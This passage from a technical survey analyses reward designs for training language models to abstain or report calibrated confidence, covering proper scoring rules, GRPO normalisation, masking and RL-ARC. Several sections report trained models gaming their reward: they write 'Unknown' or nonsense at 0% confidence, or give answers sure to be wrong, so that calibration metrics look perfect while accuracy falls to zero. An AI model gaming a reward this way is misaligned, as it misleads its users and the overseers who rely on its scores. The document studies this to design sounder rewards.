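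Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar all-or-nothing pattern on grade-school mathematics. Their starting model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. The reward was *r* for a correct answer and *b* for "I don't know". When 0.70 × *r* was greater than *b*, no run ended in collapse, which they define as answering at most a fifth of held-out problems. At low enough ratios of *r* to *b*, every run collapsed. The switch came close to the point predicted by the model's average success rate. An ideal model would instead answer the easy problems and decline the hard ones.

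GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also shift the threshold. When a model rarely answers, a group of *G* responses usually contains at most one answer. Che and colleagues show that this answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The update therefore favours answering whenever *p* is above 0.5. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82, but the update also trains the model to answer when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.82. TruthRL's threshold is unaffected because it uses a penalty of 1, the only value that sets the intended threshold at 0.5.

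### Stating the threshold in the prompt

One way to serve different users is to let each state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues call a question an "open rubric" question when the prompt explains how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They tested four then-leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. They still did not abstain enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalties for an error were 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

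Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response. They told models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2 about penalties from 1 to 100, and abstention stayed near zero throughout. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the difference, but in both, telling a model about a large penalty didn't make it cautious enough.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with the threshold stated in the prompt. For each question, they drew *t* at random between 0 and 1 and applied the matching penalty. The model barely responded to the stated threshold, and it refused too often even at *t* = 0, where guessing carries no penalty. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning a consistent strategy from so many different thresholds.

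*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure largely to dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The penalty for each wrong answer is 1 at *t* = 0.5 and 9 at *t* = 0.9.

| | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5, no division | +0.75 | −0.25 |
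| t = 0.9, no division | +6.75 | −2.25 |
| t = 0.5, with division | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| t = 0.9, with division | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The division erases the difference between the thresholds in any group with only two different rewards. A group keeps some of that information only if it contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare in training.

Once the division is removed, the penalty grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, and a few large penalties can dominate an update. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b. The best decision stays the same because the average reward for answering keeps its sign. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when *b* was fixed at 0, and the model hardly distinguished the thresholds when *b* was fixed at 1, so they raise *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

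On average across eight test sets, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. When they put the division back, the model again behaved almost the same at every threshold. Their 30-billion-parameter model still had difficulty with factual recall. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy on answered questions was an average of 21 points below the requested level, compared with 27 after correctness-only training.

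A stated confidence threshold lets each user set a tolerance for error, but a single response shows only whether the model placed its confidence above or below that threshold. To learn whether the model's confidence is 0.76 or 0.99, the user would have to ask again with other thresholds.

### Averaging over thresholds makes the reward strictly proper

The alternative is to ask the model for one confidence figure *c* and to score that figure at many thresholds. The grader treats the model as having answered at every threshold up to *c* and as having abstained at every threshold above it. It then averages the rewards, giving each threshold *t* a weight w(t). The result is a reward pair:

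f(c) = ∫ from 0 to c of w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫ from 0 to c of w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

For a model with success probability *p*, the average reward is

E(c, p) = ∫ from 0 to c of w(t) × (p − t)/(1 − t) dt.

Raising *c* makes the model answer at more thresholds, which increases the average reward until *c* reaches *p* and decreases it after that. The slope of the average reward is w(c) × (p − c)/(1 − c), so the *h* in the slope condition is −w(c)/(1 − c). The reward is therefore strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere. If the weight is zero over a range of thresholds, the average reward is flat across that range.

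The table shows the average reward at *p* = 0.7 for three choices of weight. The first is 1 at every threshold. The second is 0 between 0.6 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The third puts all the weight on 0.75, which gives the single-threshold reward.

| Stated confidence | Even weight | Gap from 0.6 to 0.9 | Only 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.339 | 0.325 | 0 |
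| 0.90 | 0.209 | 0.325 | −0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.167 | −0.2 |

With even weight, a report of 0.70 earns more than any other, but with the gap, every report from 0.6 to 0.9 earns the same. A few separate thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, divide the scale into four ranges, and all reports within a range earn the same reward. This trains the model to choose the right range but not a figure within it.

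Schervish's 1989 theorem, which describes any proper reward as a distribution of weight over cut-offs, already contained the general idea. Two recent papers apply it to abstention by language models. In one of them, *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) weight all cut-offs equally, which gives the Brier-log hybrid. They also prove that the honest report is the only optimal one whenever the weight is positive almost everywhere.

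They use this score to evaluate models, not to train them. A model that always states zero confidence scores 0, so a negative score means that acting on the model's confidence does more harm than ignoring its answers. All twelve models they tested scored below zero on SimpleQA. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the problems right and scored −5.1. When they gave more weight to demanding users, with w(t) = 3t², GPT-4o's score fell to −13.6.

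In the other paper, Wu, Liu and colleagues turned to averaging after their prompts failed. They first rescaled the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The best decision is still to answer when *p* is above *t*, but the penalty for a wrong answer is now the same at every threshold. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the correctness-plus-Brier reward, which here follows from assuming that all tolerances for error are equally common.

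Both papers spread the thresholds evenly, but the rescaling leads to different rewards. In the original units, a wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 99 points at *t* = 0.99, so demanding users strongly influence the average. The rescaling removes that influence by multiplying the stakes at each threshold by 2(1 − t). Correctness plus Brier therefore corresponds to w(t) = 2(1 − t) in the formulas for *f* and *g* above. The even-weight reward penalizes confident errors more, and a developer's choice between the two rewards should depend on how much the most demanding users matter.

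Tan and colleagues prove that this construction covers every smooth reward that is at least weakly proper and never makes it worthwhile to get an answer wrong. Each such reward is an average over thresholds plus a constant for correct answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong answers. The correctness-only reward is the case where the constants are 1 and 0 and no threshold has any weight.

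### What training with the averaged reward achieved

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with PPO, once with the correctness-only reward and once with the averaged one. They tested both resulting models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
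|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.72 |
| Correctness-only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.79 |
| Averaged over even thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.90 |

Correctness-only training lowered the calibration error by 7 points and raised accuracy by the same amount. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean stated confidence stayed at about 92%, as one would expect if the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence and nothing else changes it much. The same calculation gives a mean of about 57% with the averaged reward. The model trained with that reward also separated right from wrong answers better and was no less accurate. On the easier AIME 2024 problems, its calibration error was 0.032, against 0.223 for the correctness-only model.

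Some of the improvement carried over to factual questions, although the model was trained only on mathematics. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, and calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That error is still large for a model that gets only 6% of these questions right. A developer who needs honest confidence on factual questions should therefore train the model on some, or at least test it on them before relying on the confidence it reports.

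### How often models guess when they can't answer correctly

The results above also show how often a model guesses on questions it doesn't answer correctly, measured as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, this rate was 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's rate rose to 98%.

These rates don't show which rewards OpenAI used in training, and a difference in the reward is only one possible explanation. In the CRAG experiments by Wei and colleagues, the rate was 99% with an abstention reward of −1, 45% with 0 and 32% with +0.5. A low rate doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to abstain, because a model can lower it by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

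## How to reward honest confidence without harming accuracy

The averaged threshold reward gives credit for both correct answers and honest confidence. A reward that scores only the stated confidence can harm accuracy, because the model also chooses its answer and can score well by giving one it knows is wrong and reporting low confidence in it.

Suppose the reward is only the reversed Brier score. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21 on average if it honestly states 70%. If it instead writes "Unknown" and states 0%, the grader marks the answer wrong, which matches the stated confidence exactly, so the model earns 0, the highest possible score. An honest attempt with probability p of being right averages −p(1 − p), which is below 0 unless the answer is certain. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. Both scores are strictly proper, but the model can gain by switching to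 an answer that is sure to be wrong.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with each of these two scores on four sets of questions. Before this training, the model got between 16% and 44% of the test questions right, depending on the set. Afterwards it got at most 0.03% right at any level of difficulty. Two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, abstained on at least 92% of questions under the same scores. Damani and colleagues trained a model for accuracy, then continued its training with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its ECE and Brier score both a perfect 0.

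### Correctness minus the Brier score

The combined reward of Damani and colleagues removes this incentive. It gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score whether the answer is correct or not. A correct answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%.

Their theorem about this reward has two halves. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when *c* = *p*. Among honestly reported answers, it is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Both halves follow from the earlier formula for the average reward:

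p² − (c − p)²

The term (*c* − *p*)² is zero when *c* = *p* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes the average reward. That maximum is *p*², which rises as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so answers that are more likely to be correct get a higher average reward.

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a 70% chance of being right and "Sydney" 20%. With honest reports, "Canberra" earns 0.49 on average and "Sydney" earns 0.04, while "Unknown" at 0% earns nothing. "Sydney" can't average more than 0.04, whatever confidence the model reports. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and honestly reporting the chance that it is right.

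### Why a logarithmic term can break the second half

If a developer replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, a correct answer earns 1 + ln *c* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *c*). The first half of the theorem still holds because the point for correctness doesn't depend on *c*, but the second half fails, as the average reward for an honest report shows.

| Success probability | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
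|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

In the last column, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right does better by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. The same is true whenever that chance, *p*, is below about 0.65.

A bigger bonus for correctness shrinks the problem but can't remove it. With a bonus of λ, the slope of the average reward for honest reporting is λ + ln(p/(1 − p)), and the logarithm goes to minus infinity as *p* approaches 0. With λ = 5, the average still falls as *p* rises from 0 to about 0.007. The Brier score avoids this because it is bounded, so a bonus of one point is enough to outweigh it at every value of *p*.

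Damani and colleagues compared the Brier and logarithmic terms on a guessing game designed to keep the model uncertain. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with 0% confidence. With the Brier term, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. With the logarithmic term, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and predicted no draws correctly.

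On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from two paragraphs, the logarithmic version showed no sign of this behaviour. It reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size.

Capping the reports also makes a logarithmic term safe if its weight is small enough. Tan and colleagues counted the lowest confidence their models could report as about 0.5%. If the logarithmic term has a weight of about 0.19, the point for a correct answer outweighs it at every report from 0.5% up. Accuracy under this reward was close to accuracy under the correctness-only reward on all four sets of questions.

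### Why the extension needs strict propriety

Damani and colleagues say their result extends to any bounded proper scoring rule combined with a suitable bonus for correctness. They define "proper" in the weak sense, which includes rules under which other reports can earn the same expected score as the honest one.

A score that is 0 whatever the model states and whatever the outcome is bounded and meets the definition, because an honest report scores as well as any other. Adding it to the point for correctness leaves the correctness-only reward, which does not train the model's confidence report at all. The extension therefore needs the word "strictly". The formal version in the paper's appendix includes it, but the abstract and the main text don't.

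### What training with the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with some of the necessary evidence missing, and tested it on 1,000 questions with all the evidence present. The combined reward gave an ECE of 0.03, an AUROC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 62.1%. Correctness-only training gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The confidence reports of the model trained with the combined reward covered the whole scale, with many between 40% and 80%, so it hadn't achieved the low ECE by repeating one average figure.

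On six other datasets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science, the ECE was 0.21 versus 0.46, and accuracy was 56.2% versus 53.9%. An error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

The improvement appeared in more than one model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with the combined reward and 0.38 without it, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 with it and 0.36 without it. The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in both models.

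The prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a figure. The researchers tested both models with and without this analysis to separate its effect from the reward's.

| Training reward | Analysis at test time | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | Tokens per answer, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
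| Combined | no | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness-only | yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness-only | no | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis adds a little more but uses about twice as many tokens. However, the model in the second row wrote analyses throughout its training and skipped them only during the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it never learned to write them.

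On mathematics, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). But the analyses were generic, so Damani and colleagues trained another version that first imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Its ECE improved to 0.08, but its accuracy on non-mathematical datasets was 43.8%, against 50.9% without this step. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. A developer who sees accuracy fall after adding a confidence reward should therefore read some outputs before concluding that the reward caused the drop.

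Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained three models on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. Compared with correctness-only training, the combined reward lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. By the theorem, the best policy under the combined reward gives the likeliest answers, but training may get closer to that policy under some rewards than under others.

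### How much weight the confidence term can have

A developer who cares a lot about calibration may want to give the Brier term more weight. To see how much weight is safe, we can check f(c) − g(c), the extra reward the model gets for being right instead of wrong when it reports the same confidence c. If this difference is negative for some c, a model that reports that confidence earns more when its answer is wrong.

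Under a proper reward, *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases, so the gain is smallest at *c* = 0. It is enough to check that

f(0) ≥ g(0).

In words, a correct answer with 0% confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth proper reward never favours deliberate errors if and only if it meets this condition. (For a reward like the logarithmic one, which has no finite value at 0, the condition applies to the limit as *c* approaches 0.)

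With a weight of *k* on the Brier term, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so *k* can be at most 1. The combined reward uses this maximum, *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, the honest average is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right would then average −0.08 for an honest attempt and 0 for giving up.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards. HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the ten paragraphs that come with each question. The removed paragraphs are irrelevant to the easy questions and necessary for the hard ones. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems.

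| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 67.4% | 42.4% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 67.1% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 2.0% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 66.8% | 26.4% |

Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions by more than half and on the easy ones by about a sixth. This fits the arithmetic, since giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. The other two models also lost accuracy on the hard questions. Qwen3-4B scored 13.8%, compared with 21.3% under the correctness-only reward, and Gemma 4 E2B scored 6.7%, compared with 16.9%.

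The responses from the last training step under the doubled Brier term show the model choosing which questions to attempt. The model responded to each question eight times. On one question, it gave essentially the same answer every time, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it tried twice and gave up six times, with replies such as "Unknown" at 0%. On a third, where it lacked the necessary information, it gave up all eight times.

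The incentive to give up doesn't always harm accuracy. The doubled Brier term did no visible harm on BigMath, even on hard problems the model got right only about 32% of the time, but it destroyed accuracy completely on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open, so a developer can't assume that a reward that worked on one dataset will be safe on another.

Measures of calibration won't reveal the problem, because they improve as it gets worse. These are the results on all of HotpotQA-Modified:

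| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.75 | 0.213 |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.89 | 0.168 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.054 |

If a model gives up on a question and reports 0% confidence, that counts as a perfect forecast. The model in the last row has the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC but is nearly useless. The average combined reward (last column) ranks the models sensibly because it also counts correct answers.

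### A safe reward that still lost accuracy

The Brier-log hybrid is strictly proper and meets the condition, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Yet the model trained with it reached only 26.4% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 42.4% for correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues suggest that the hybrid's heavy penalty for confident errors favours responses with low stated confidence. Those responses are less often correct, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from.

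A related problem is that the condition guarantees a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one, but allows the difference to be very small. At a stated confidence of 10%, a correct answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one under the correctness-only reward, 0.2 more under the combined reward and only about 0.1 more under the hybrid. On a set of problems where the starting model was right only 16% of the time, honest reports are mostly low, so the model has little incentive to improve its answers.

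Giving the Brier term less weight can strengthen that incentive. With *k* = 0.5, a correct answer at 10% confidence earns 0.6 more than a wrong one. The reward stays strictly proper, but the lower weight also halves the penalty for a dishonest report. Tan and colleagues tested weights of 1 and 2 but none below 1, so it isn't known how much accuracy a lower weight would have saved on DeepMath.

### Separate classifiers and probes

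A developer can avoid the trap by training the confidence figure separately from the answer. The most complete way to separate them is to leave the answering model unchanged and have another model estimate its confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this with the model they had trained for correctness. They gave a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B the question and the first model's full solution, and trained it to predict whether the answer was correct. They also tried a linear probe, a much simpler predictor that computes one weighted sum of the first model's internal activations.

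The training loss for the classifier in the table below is the negative logarithmic score. That score is safe here because the classifier has no control over the answer. The last row shows a method, explained in the next subsection, that trains only the part of the response that states the confidence.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
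| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Brier score on the report only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The classifier can't reduce accuracy, and on familiar questions it is nearly as good as the combined reward. On mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. It is weak on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC dropped to 0.58. Lee and Lee found the same pattern with a separate confidence estimator for Qwen3-8B. The estimator's AUROC was 0.83 on mathematics and 0.57 on other subjects.

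Damani and colleagues offer several possible reasons why training with the combined reward generalizes better. One is that a single model can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. Another is that the model's reports must keep adapting as its answers improve during training, which may make the reports more robust.

A classifier of this size also requires the developer to train and run a second large model. It is a reasonable choice if the deployed questions resemble the training questions and the developer can't risk changing the answering model. The user then sees the classifier's confidence figure, and the answering model is still not trained to report its own confidence.

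### Masking the gradient

Training can also separate the two with less compute by keeping one model and applying each reward only to the tokens it concerns. The correctness reward updates the reasoning and the answer, and the confidence reward updates only the tokens that state the confidence, including any written analysis. Researchers call this *masking* the gradient.

Without masking, training can penalize a correct solution for the confidence stated after it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, stating 90% confidence three times and 10% once. Under the combined reward, the first three responses earn 0.99 and the last earns 0.19, so the average is 0.79. The last response has an advantage of −0.60, which standard GRPO applies to every token, so the update makes its correct solution less likely. If the stated confidence is unrelated to the solution, this noise averages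 out over many samples, but it can slow training.

With a mask, the confidence reward no longer acts directly on the answer, so the condition f(0) ≥ g(0) is unnecessary. A developer can use the Brier score alone, the logarithmic score or any weight. The separation isn't perfect, because the answer and the report still share parameters.

In the last row of the table, Damani and colleagues started from their accurate model and applied the Brier score only to the analysis and the confidence figure. This mask prevented the collapse they had seen without it, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%. But the AUROC was 0.53, which means the confidence figures hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the accurate model may have been a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs had become less varied, or that learning accuracy and calibration together helps both. Training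 with the combined reward started from the base model instead, so comparing the two results can't show which explanation is right.

Singh and colleagues found more benefit from this separation in their football forecaster, where ordinary training had corrupted the reasoning. The model output only a probability, so it had no separate answer to get wrong. The version that matched the betting market stated the probability without reasoning. In another version, the model reasoned first and a mask excluded the reasoning from the update, which preserved reasoning that led to the forecast.

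A simple table-based estimator reached the same Brier score as the trained model, so the task does not show that masked reasoning improves a forecast. It does show that a confidence reward can damage reasoning.

### How accuracy and calibration can conflict despite the theorem

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026) argues more generally for separation, on the grounds that there is a "fundamental gradient conflict" between maximizing accuracy and minimizing calibration error. Its method, DCPO, trains the model's written answer and confidence figure with independent signals. In experiments on mathematics and programming, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods compared.

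This conflict is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem that the combined reward serves both aims at once. The theorem describes the best policy, while the conflict arises in the updates made before the model reaches that policy.

The combined reward is an example. At a fixed report *c*, being right instead of wrong changes the reward by 1 through the correctness term and by c² − (1 − c)², or 2c − 1, through the Brier term. The Brier part is negative for any report below 50%.

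| Stated confidence | Gain from correctness | Gain from Brier term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 50% | +1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 80% | +1 | +0.6 | +1.6 |

When the model states 20% confidence, the Brier term on its own rewards a wrong answer more than a correct one. This conflicts with the correctness term, but the theorem holds because the correctness term is always at least as strong. If the Brier term had a weight of 2, a correct answer stated at 20% would earn 0.2 less than a wrong one, and the conflict would start to reduce accuracy.

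The theorem also assumes that the model can freely choose the best answer and the best report for every question. Real training can get stuck before the model learns to do this. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs with the combined reward, average confidence stayed at about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. The model's written analysis often expressed high confidence, so it had probably read the scale of 0 to 100 as 0 to 10. The same problem occurred in runs with two other rewards and mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

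A conflict between gradients is therefore a reason to watch accuracy during training, but a combined reward may still work. DCPO's results favour separation, while Damani and colleagues got better calibration from joint training than from their masked version. The combined reward with a weight of 1 or less is simpler for a developer to start with, and masking is worth trying if accuracy falls.

Tan and colleagues describe DCPO's confidence reward as the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and point out that it isn't proper. If the stated confidence were compared with a single graded answer, this reward would push the report to 0 or 1. The distortion can be much smaller when the comparison is with an average. For example, if the target were the share of correct answers among eight independent attempts, each with a 70% chance of success,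 the best report would be the median share, 75%.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, keeps the combined reward but asks the model for a second figure, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. Let *r* be this figure and *c* the confidence in the answer, and let *u* and *v* be positive weights. The rewards are

correct answer: 1 − (1 − c)² − u(c − r)²

wrong answer: −c² − vr²

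The extra term penalizes a gap between the two figures when the answer is correct, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. It is meant to stop the model from stating high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning. But no grader checks the reasoning, so both figures depend on whether the final answer is correct.

The extra terms make the reward improper. Wrong answers push *r* down, and correct answers pull *c* towards *r*, so the best value of *c* ends up below *p*. Setting both slopes to zero gives

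c = p / (1 + uvp(1 − p)/(up + v(1 − p))).

The size of the bias depends on the weights. With both weights at 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating about 58%. With both at 0.1, it does best by stating about 69%.

Even so, RL-ARC did better than the combined reward in Lee and Lee's experiments.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
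|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Combined | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Combined | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | Combined | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Lee and Lee attribute the result to the information in the reasoning confidence, but the downward bias could also explain part of it. Models trained with the combined reward are still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a reward that favours lower figures would reduce their ECE there even if they had learned nothing new about which answers to trust. On other subjects, ECE fell for all three models while AUROC stayed the same for two of them, which fits this explanation. The higher AUROC for Qwen3-8B suggests the second figure may also carry some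 real information.

If the benefit comes mostly from the bias, it could disappear on questions where the model is already well calibrated, and the reward would then train the model to understate its confidence. A developer could test where the benefit comes from by using the formula above to lower the figures from a model trained with the combined reward, then checking how much of RL-ARC's advantage remains.

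## How steep a reward must be to train precise reports

A strictly proper reward is highest on average only when the report is honest, but a dishonest report can lower that average only slightly. Under the Brier score, with or without an added point for a correct answer, a report that is off by *e* lowers the average reward by *e*². A model that has a 70% chance of being right but reports 80% therefore loses only 0.01 on average.

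For other smooth rewards, a report that differs from *p* by a small error *e* lowers the expected reward by about −h(p)*e*²/2, where *h* is the function in the slope condition. So −h measures how steep the reward is around the honest report. It is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 0 everywhere for the correctness-only reward.

### Signal and noise at a success probability of 0.7

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% earns 0.01 more on average than stating 80%, and this difference is the signal that training has to detect. The signal is noisy because the reward for either report depends heavily on whether the answer happens to be right.

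| | If correct | If wrong | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier, stating 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.4116 |
| Correctness plus Brier, stating 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.48 | 0.5376 |
| Brier alone, stating 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.0336 |
| Brier alone, stating 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 | 0.0756 |
| Reward for 0.70 minus reward for 0.80, same answer | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 0.0084 |

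Each variance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared gap between the two possible rewards. In the top row, that is 0.21 × 1.40².

If the model states each figure after *n* separate answers, the difference between the two average rewards has a variance of (0.4116 + 0.5376)/*n* under correctness plus Brier. The standard error, which is the square root of this variance, falls to 0.01, the size of the signal, when *n* is 0.9492/0.0001, or about 9,500. Under the Brier term alone, reaching the same standard error takes about 1,100 answers with each figure. If the grader scores both figures on the same answers, it takes 84 answers.

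One standard error is a lenient threshold, since the worse report would still score higher about 16% of the time. Requiring two standard errors takes four times as many samples. The size of the reporting error affects the number of samples even more, as the next table shows for a threshold of one standard error.

| Report compared with 0.70 | Average loss | Correctness plus Brier | Brier alone | Both reports on the same answers |
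|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0625 | 300 | 52 | 13 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 9,500 | 1,100 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 141,000 | 14,000 | 336 |
| 0.71 | 0.0001 | 84 million | 7 million | 8,400 |

Training can therefore correct gross overconfidence quickly but take a very long time to teach the last few points of precision. The counts show which arrangements make the signal easier to find, but they don't predict how long a training run will take, because a real model changes after every batch and can state any of a hundred figures.

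### Where the noise comes from and how to reduce it

At a stated 70%, being right instead of wrong changes the combined reward by 1.40, of which 1 is the point for correctness. That point doesn't depend on the report, so it only adds noise when training the report. A developer who halves the weight of the Brier term to protect accuracy also halves the signal, which raises the number of samples needed from 9,500 to about 26,000. Multiplying the whole reward by ten doesn't help, because the noise and the signal grow by the same factor.

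If the model writes 70 and 80 equally often, the policy gradient needs about 14,200 responses with each figure when training subtracts no baseline from the reward, and about 9,500 when it subtracts the average reward. No other constant baseline does better, because a constant can't cancel the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

However, the baseline for the confidence figure can depend on the answer and its grade without changing the average update, because the model writes the figure after the answer, so the figure can't affect the answer or its grade. In this example, the baseline would be 0.935 after a correct answer and −0.565 after a wrong one, the average of the two possible rewards in each case.

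| Stated confidence | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 0.80 | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |

Now 42 responses with each figure, or 84 in all, are enough. The model doesn't have to write both figures after the same answer, because the grader can calculate what any figure would have earned. The developer should apply this baseline only to the tokens that state the confidence, as in the separate training described earlier, because on the answer's tokens it would cancel the reward for being right.

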